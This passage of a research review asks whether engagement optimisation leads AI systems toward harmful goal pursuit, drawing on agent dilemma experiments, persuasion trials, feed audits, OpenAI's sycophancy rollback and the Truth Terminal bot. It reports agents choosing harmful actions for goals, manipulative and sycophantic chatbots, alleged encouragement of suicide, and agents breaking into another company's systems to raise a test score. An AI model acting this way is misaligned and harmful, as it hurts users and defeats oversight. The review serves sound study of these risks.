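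$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H,$$

where $P$ is the probability of choosing the harm, $G$ is the importance of the goal and $H$ is the severity of the harm. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing the harm, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The rule has the same form as the fixed linear policy in *Alignment by Socialization*.

The rule explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm it was paired with raised the figure only to 59%, so the two effects mostly add together. Giving every goal and every harm its own effect raised it to 81%, which suggests that the model also responds to features of particular goals and harms that the two scores don't capture.

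An invented example shows what adding means in practice. Suppose $\alpha = 0$, $\beta_G = 2$ and $\beta_H = 3$, and that zero stands for an average goal or harm. Quip is deciding whether to post a false story. The probability that it does so is:

| | Average harm ($H=0$) | Serious harm ($H=1$) | Grave harm ($H=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal ($G=0$) | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Important goal ($G=1$) | 88% | 27% | 2% |
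| Vital goal ($G=2$) | 98% | 73% | 12% |

The probability always rises with the importance of the goal and falls with the severity of the harm. If both increase together, it goes from 50% to 27% and then to 12%. If the two weights were exchanged, it would go from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. As with the fixed linear policy, a test with ordinary goals and harms could mislead in either direction. The test gives 50% in both cases, so a researcher would have to measure the two weights separately to find out which direction applies.

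This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the goal stakes and found no effect, in a setting where the goal rarely required the shortcut. Simhi and colleagues raised both kinds of stakes, and each had the effect the rule predicts in the models that responded to it. The rule may also explain why GPT‑5 and Sonnet 4 barely reacted to a larger benefit. In the table, moving from an average to an important goal adds 38 points when the harm is average but less than 2 points when it is grave. A model that already refuses almost every time can show little sensitivity to the goal, but it might still stop refusing if the goal were important enough.

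The distinction does not explain the results on medical confidentiality. In more serious cases, keeping the secret might do more damage, so severity was a reason to break the rule. Either option can cause harm, and a study that reports only "high stakes" leaves out which option the higher stakes made more harmful. The distinction also does not explain the memory experiment, in which a note changed the agent's behaviour while the payment and the account stayed the same.

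Another possibility is that models treat harm as a line to cross instead of a quantity to weigh. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, describe an agent that chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{I}(R(a) > \delta),$$

where $U$ is how well the action serves the task and $R$ is how badly it violates a safety constraint. The last factor is 1 if the violation exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is either $\lambda$ or nothing. If $\lambda$ is 5, the agent will cross the line for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4, and it makes no difference whether the victim would lose a weekend or a life. Such an agent would get no more careful as harm became graver, though greater rewards would still tempt it. The results from *ManagerBench* count against this as a full description, unless tripling the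 share of people harmed pushed many scenarios over the threshold.

The same paper tested ten models in simulated dilemmas about coding, security, finance and healthcare, and most chose a harmful action in more than 65% of cases. The difference from the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices* is probably due more to the design of the scenarios than to the stakes. A program rewrote each dilemma until another model rated the conflict sharp enough, and half of the available actions were harmful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, by contrast, tried not to nudge the agents at all.

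It would be useful to fit Jaipersaud and Creager's rule to mild conflicts and use it to predict grave ones, since nobody can safely stage a real catastrophe to see what an agent does. They partly tested this by leaving out every conflict involving one goal or one harm, and the rule predicted the missing choices almost as well as before. But the remaining conflicts still covered most of the range from brief delays to a hundred deaths, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would predict choices about harms outside the range used to fit it. Fitting the rule before and after engagement training would show whether such training changes the weight a model gives to its goals or to harm, but none of these experiments does that.

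### From a stated choice to an action

The choices behind the rule were single letters, A or B. To test whether these choices carried over into actions, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted one of the letters as the model's answer and then asked the model to act by calling a tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal, so in this narrow setting its stated choice strongly predicted its action.

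The rate of harm changed a great deal when the conflict looked more like real work. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into short stories. This made the model much more likely to refuse, but the conflicts kept roughly the same order from least to most likely to produce harm. For the same stories, the average probability of harm was 38% when the model answered with a letter, 48% when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% when it had to call a tool. The goals and harms were the same throughout, so asking a model what it would do can give very different results from having it act.

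They also gave the model a simulated mailbox. When its instructions stated that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, it took that action in 45% of runs. The rate fell to 25% when it had the relevant messages open but had to work this out for itself, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

That last figure is low partly because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Of the runs in which it did decide, roughly one in six was harmful. If a more capable model decided more often, its overall rate of harm could rise without any change in how it weighs goals against harms.

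## Trials of whether AI can move people to act

An agent without access to anything dangerous could still do serious harm by persuading someone who has that access. For example, Quip can't withdraw money from a bank, but its post could persuade followers to withdraw theirs. Persuasion is therefore an obvious candidate for a capability that transfers from low-stakes to high-stakes settings, and researchers can test it directly on people.

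Some trials measure *attention*, such as clicks or time spent talking. Most measure *opinion*, by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. A few measure *action*, such as signing a petition or giving money away. Someone might read everything Quip posts about a bank without believing it, or believe it but leave their savings where they are.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

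The largest trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured changes in opinion. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants earned a fixed fee for at least two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven, so many people continued without extra pay. The conversations moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT‑4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the initial change.

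The researchers then estimated what made a model more persuasive, and checked the accuracy of its claims:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | +1.59 | Higher in larger models, if their later training was the same |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (open-weight models) | +2.32 | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
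| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | In the March 2025 GPT‑4o, 62% accurate instead of 78% |
| March 2025 version of GPT‑4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 | – |

A reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT‑4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, and training open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not measurably help.

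According to the fitted trend, each tenfold increase in a model's training computation adds 1.59 points. The two versions of GPT‑4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size and differed only in how OpenAI trained them after they had learned to predict text. Gaining 3.5 points through size alone would take about 160 times the computation.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Accuracy fell, but false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make facts up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. The lower accuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

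### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. They paid 6,923 participants about £12 an hour to hold text conversations, without telling them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

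The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). The AI models also moved opinions by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Forty-three debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, the AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

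In this trial, keeping people talking longer did not always mean persuading them more. People stayed for 6.4 exchanges with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, but the slowed AI moved their opinions 4.2 points less. They stayed for only 4.7 exchanges with the coached debaters, who were as persuasive as the slowed AI.

The last of the four experiments measured action. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p) and Claude raised it by 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p). The difference was 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). Claude was about three times as effective, though that ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers'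 effect could have been very small. The canvassers worked in text and might have done better face to face.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, and found that the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the fundraising conversations received another £1 to keep or donate about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

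This matters a great deal to a charity that wants regular donors, but less for an irreversible act. An employee who wires a company's savings abroad can't reverse the transfer by having doubts a week later, so the persuasion only has to last until the money is sent. The trial's more serious limit is that it tested a small act. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than breaking a rule at work, and the trial does not show how quickly the effect shrinks as the act gets harder.

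### When opinion and action come apart

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), measured opinion and action in 14,779 paid participants. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare by entering their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first experiment, it also raised donations by 4.9% of a cash bonus. The researchers measured these effects immediately and did not report whether people remained willing to act later.

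The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Both sets are small, and the result for the 15 combinations is compatible with a correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate link could still exist. But giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine every technique.

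Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. A chatbot can evidently get people to act on a view they already hold without changing that view.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a Google DeepMind trial with 10,101 crowdworkers in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a control group read cards that argued for one side. In the policy task, people who talked to Gemini were more likely than the control group to sign a petition, but there was no detectable increase in donations from their bonuses. In the investment task, they were more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen funds, but no more likely to ask to see an adviser. In the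 health task, Gemini changed some opinions but did not increase spending on the supplement or requests for advice. Because the control group also read one-sided arguments, these null results mean only that Gemini was no better than written arguments, and it may still have had some effect.

In one condition, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. On policy issues, it used them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the instruction did not make it detectably better at changing opinions or getting signatures. Counting manipulative replies shows how often a model tries to manipulate people, but gives little evidence of whether the manipulation works.

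*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), reports an experiment in which 2,012 ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that promoted them. People then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, even though people who used a chatbot had been more satisfied with the experience.

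The chatbot therefore did not make people more willing to give up a dollar for a book, but it probably changed which books they gave it up for. If 35% of people kept the book they chose, whether or not it was sponsored, about 21% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot would have ended up with a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who searched. An AI that can't make people spend more might still redirect money they already planned to spend, as some payment frauds do.

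The evidence on voting is limited to opinions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that, in the American experiment, Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects were weaker a month later, and the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. A commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure isn't comparable with the four-point shift, because someone can feel warmer towards a candidate and still vote against them.

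### Training on clicks

Researchers told all these chatbots to persuade, and where they also trained for persuasion, the training signal was a measured change in opinion. The closest thing to a trial of engagement training is *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta. They collected past adverts that differed only in wording and trained a reward model to predict which version would get more clicks. They then used the reward model to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning.

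For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers had access to either a click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate good adverts. Those with the click-trained model had a click-through rate 6.7% higher in relative terms ($p = 0.03$), enough to raise a rate of 3.0% to 3.2%. Nobody paid the Facebook users to look at the adverts, so the result is more realistic than those from the paid trials. Better wording may not explain the whole increase, because advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, which gave Facebook's delivery system more chances to find a successful one.

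This result is about attention. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to be a good training signal, and they did not report whether purchases rose. In the human check in *Moloch's Bargain*, people only said which product they would prefer to buy. As far as the published trials show, nobody has trained a language model on engagement and then measured whether it became better at getting people to do something that takes significant money or effort.

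OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the newer GPT‑4o's training to identify what caused its 3.5-point gain, so the model is not a clear example. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training a later version, but the one that gained 3.5 points dates from March 2025, before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

Engagement training could plausibly make a model worse at changing minds, because a sycophantic chatbot that agrees with everything doesn't push people towards a different view. The petition results suggest that such a model might still be good at getting people to act, because the people most likely to sign already supported the cause. Quip's followers have chosen to follow it, so it wouldn't need to change their minds. The petition experiments did not test whether flattering people makes them more likely to act on their beliefs, and that question remains open.

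An engagement-trained system could also cause more action without being any more persuasive in each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to moving people with AI may be getting them to listen at all, which researchers solved by paying them. If an account reaches $N$ people, a share $s$ of them has a conversation with it, and each conversation raises the chance of an act by $e$, the expected number of additional acts is

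$$N \times s \times e.$$

If 1% of Quip's 400,000 followers talked to it about a petition, and the smaller of the two petition effects, 12.8 points, applied to them, Quip would gain about 510 signatures. Doubling the share of followers who talk to it would add as many signatures as doubling its persuasiveness, and engagement training aims directly at increasing that share. The effect on unpaid followers could be smaller than 12.8 points, since they can leave whenever they like, or larger if they trust Quip more than participants trusted an unknown chat partner.

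## What recommender systems and chatbots have done in use

Recommender systems have optimised for engagement longer than chatbots have, and on far more people than any trial could recruit. Their record shows how such systems affect real users, who can close the app whenever they like. The language models behind chatbots, however, are closer to systems that could take high-stakes actions.

### How a ranker learns

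A platform trains its ranker on records of users, the posts they saw, and what they did next. Training adjusts the ranker so that its predictions, such as the chance of a reply, come closer to what people did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Platforms also test different versions of a ranker on random groups of users, partly to find the one that brings the most people back, which is the kind of selection step that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

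A ranker only chooses and orders posts, but its choices can have effects that last beyond a single visit, because people follow accounts they discover in the feed and writers produce more of what spreads. These effects can occur even if the ranker has no internal representation of them.

### The tweets that Twitter's ranker favoured

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranker in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets helps separate the ranker's influence from the user's own choices, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the feed is sorted. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

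| What participants rated | Ranker's tweets compared with the most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
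| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the ranker's average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the most recent tweets. For political tweets, the figure would be 77%. GPT‑4's ratings of the tweets' content showed the same pattern.

The last row of the table shows a gap, at least for politics, between engagement and what users say they value. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranker than with a chronological feed, yet participants were less keen on the political tweets the ranker chose.

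Replacing clicks with considered ratings might not remove the hostility. For each user, Milli and colleagues made a third feed of the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranker's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Tweets attacking those opponents remained about as common. A pool of only about 20 tweets may have contained few civil ones from the other side.

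### Whether hostile feeds change people

Participants in the audit had to read tweets they might normally have scrolled past. They reported how each tweet made them feel at the time, so the audit can't show whether their feelings changed for longer. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this by changing the feeds of 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that left their feeds alone for three days and then altered them for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them.

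The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they used the feed, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

The hostile posts attracted no more engagement than milder political posts, although political posts as a whole attracted more than other posts. A ranker may therefore amplify some hostility by favouring political posts. This can't fully explain the results of the Twitter audit, where the political tweets the ranker selected were also much angrier than the most recent political tweets.

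The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months and assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from a politically varied list of outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as the gap has widened every two and a half years in the United States. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences with them.

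With the alternative feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, or about two hours more a year. X's ranker was evidently not keeping these users on the desktop site for as long as it could have. It scores posts by predicted reactions, so this doesn't prove that it was bad at its own task, but it is reason to doubt that such systems have already found the best way to hold people's attention.

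Neither experiment shows what happens after people return to their normal feeds. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants a day after the changes ended, and Stray and colleagues surveyed theirs while the new feeds were still running.

### Changes that outlast the algorithm

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found one way a feed can have lasting effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, so some participants had to switch from the feed they normally used.

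People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political views became more conservative. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their partisanship and their feelings about the two parties did not change. Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on any of these views.

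The difference may come from the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

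This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm might already have influenced whom people followed. But in the X study, only about a quarter of users had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

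None of these experiments tests Russell's claim that feeds change people to make them easier to predict. A shift in opinions isn't enough to show user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, because X's algorithm could shift opinions as a side effect of promoting posts that people react to, or because of the company's choices. Seven weeks on the feed did not make people more partisan, which is some evidence against Russell's claim. Milli and colleagues also cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links rather than recommendations.

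A platform could test Russell's claim more directly by training one ranker on immediate clicks and another on clicks over several months. It would randomly assign users to the two rankers, then show everyone the same feed and compare how often each group clicked. If the second group clicked more, and the second ranker had made recommendations that reduced its clicks at first, that would be good evidence that it had learned to change its users.

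### Years without reports of power-seeking

Recommender systems have served billions of people under strong commercial pressure, and none of the research discussed here describes one that tried to acquire resources, resist replacement or hide what it was doing. Someone might take this as evidence that engagement optimisation is unlikely to produce such behaviour in other systems.

The lack of visible power-seeking incidents involving rankers is reassuring only to the extent that a ranker could have caused one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that engagement optimisation makes systems seek power. If a power-seeking ranker would have had a 90% chance of causing a visible incident, seeing none should lower their estimate to about 9%. If that chance was only 1%, because a ranker can do nothing except order posts, their estimate should fall only to 49.7%.

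The second case seems to fit most rankers better, as they have few actions and are close to myopic. One partial exception is Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to choose notifications, which may involve some planning. Even that system can only choose whether to send a notification.

Power-seeking by a ranker would also be hard to recognise. If a post persuaded many people to delete the app, a ranker rewarded for keeping users over several months could learn to bury it, which would help the ranker stay in use. An audit could show that the post had disappeared from people's feeds, but not whether the ranker had buried it in order to stay in use or had learned only that such posts lead to fewer visits.

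The record is evidence against the strong claim that optimising for engagement will by itself turn a simple predictor into an agent with plans of its own. It provides little evidence about how the same optimisation would affect a language model that can already plan and use tools.

### How a sycophantic update passed its tests

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that had been trained with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. It believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

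A training signal that is harmless at a low weight can change a model's behaviour when a developer relies on it more, because the added weight can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points less on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

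Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

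The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. It compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much people used each one. A model that had learned to flatter people for better ratings would probably do well. A useful check would have to measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake.

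Before rolling back the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users like the model.

The update is evidence that a change in training can alter a chatbot's behaviour across many kinds of conversation. It is much weaker evidence about high-stakes goal pursuit, because OpenAI's accounts do not describe the withdrawn version doing tasks in which it could have used tools to cause serious harm, or trying to keep itself in use.

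### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The conversations were with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less able to live by their own values:

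- **Reality distortion.** The chatbot might lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that the government is spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion.** The user might let the chatbot decide what is right, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting its verdict.
- **Action distortion.** The user might let the chatbot make personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

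Other Claude models classified the conversations. A severe risk of reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. An overall average would therefore hide much of the problem, as it did for the small group of susceptible users simulated by Williams and colleagues.

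Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm, but some users described what they did afterwards. About 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Another 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

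The true rates could be higher, because people may never return to tell the chatbot what went wrong. On the other hand, the classifiers made mistakes. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a scale of only four levels, a one-level error could confuse a moderate risk with a severe one.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over the previous year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up less often than average, probably because many of these users already regretted what they had done.

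Training a chatbot on such ratings could reward harm, because a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Ratings could discourage harm only if users recognise it in time. However, people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the highest-reward answers did not much change how often this behaviour occurred. The other criteria seem to have offset whatever the ratings would have encouraged, but they did not train the reward model to penalise the behaviour.

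The problems became more common among rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It is unclear from the study whether the new models were responsible. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Companionship and irreversible harm

Some users become attached to chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that people with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. One group of users gave Claude a name, kept files about their shared history and worried about losing it when a conversation reached its length limit. Conversations showing stronger attachment were also more likely to involve distorted beliefs or actions the user regretted, although lonely or distressed people may be more prone to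 both attachment and these problems.

Claude is a general assistant, and the rates could be very different for companion apps built for friendship or romance. A company that earns money from regular use has an incentive to make users more attached to its chatbot, whether or not it trains the model on how long people spend in conversation.

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court did not decide what caused his death. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had designed GPT‑4o to make users dependent on it. OpenAI denies responsibility.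 These allegations do not establish that a chatbot caused either death or that training for engagement made it dangerous.

If such allegations are true, a companion app is not a low-stakes setting in Christiano's sense, even if most of its conversations are trivial, because retraining the model after a death can protect later users but can't undo the death.

A model that has learned to agree with people might agree with a despairing user as readily as with someone's opinion of a film, so it could cause this kind of harm without pursuing any further goal. The evidence of high-stakes goal pursuit would be stronger if a chatbot used someone's attachment to obtain something outside the conversation, such as money or a password, and tried another approach when the person refused.

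## Case reports: a posting bot and agents that broke into real systems

Truth Terminal, a language model that began posting jokes on X in 2024, is the best-known AI to have attracted an audience and then money. Some people took it as an early case of an AI manipulating humans into giving it resources. A far more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but those agents were pursuing a test score and had no audience to please.

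### How a joke bot got $50,000

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, the bot's creator, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other continuously. In one conversation, they invented a mock religion based on a vulgar internet meme. Ayrey then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on chat logs. He wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude, according to Pirate Wires, a news site that interviewed him. But because of a coding error, most of the training data came from moments when he had provoked Claude into refusing a request, and the model became a crude, attention-seeking version of him.

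The bot started posting in June. In July, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked whether it would accept a grant. The Daily Dot reports that the bot replied with a list including a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.87 Bitcoin, then worth $50,000.

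On 10 October, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a user showed it a new cryptocurrency token of the same name, GOAT, which someone else had issued for less than $2. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and it said yes within 12 minutes. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* reports that GOAT's market value was about $1.8 million before the bot began posting about it on 11 October, and $300 million by the following Wednesday.

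The bot's endorsement probably helped raise GOAT's price, but holders were also promoting the coin and kept tagging the bot to get its attention. Nobody knows how far the price would have risen if the bot had ignored them.

### Who chose the posts and held the money

Ayrey said in July 2024 that he approved the bot's posts before publication, but that its thinking and replies were its own. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, he described choosing between branches of the model's output and steering towards novelty. These accounts are consistent if the model wrote all the text and Ayrey chose which of it to publish.

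Choosing between drafts can greatly change what an account posts. Suppose that one draft in 20 asks for money. If Ayrey published drafts at random, 5% of the posts would ask for money. If he read 20 drafts for each post and published one that asked for money whenever he found one, 64% of the posts would. A reader who saw only the published posts could not tell whether the model often asked for money or Ayrey had selected the drafts that did.

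Outsiders can't check what happened. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that the creator of such a bot controls its X account and holds the private key to its wallet, so he could post or spend as the bot without anyone noticing. The essay calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after a famous chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

It is also unclear whether the bot could use its wallet. The Daily Dot could not tell whether Andreessen had sent the Bitcoin to the bot or to Ayrey, and reported that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through several other wallets. The Argentine news site MDZ reports in *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* that the bot made up an address when Andreessen asked for one, and that Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post. If this is right, the money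 would have been lost without Ayrey's correction.

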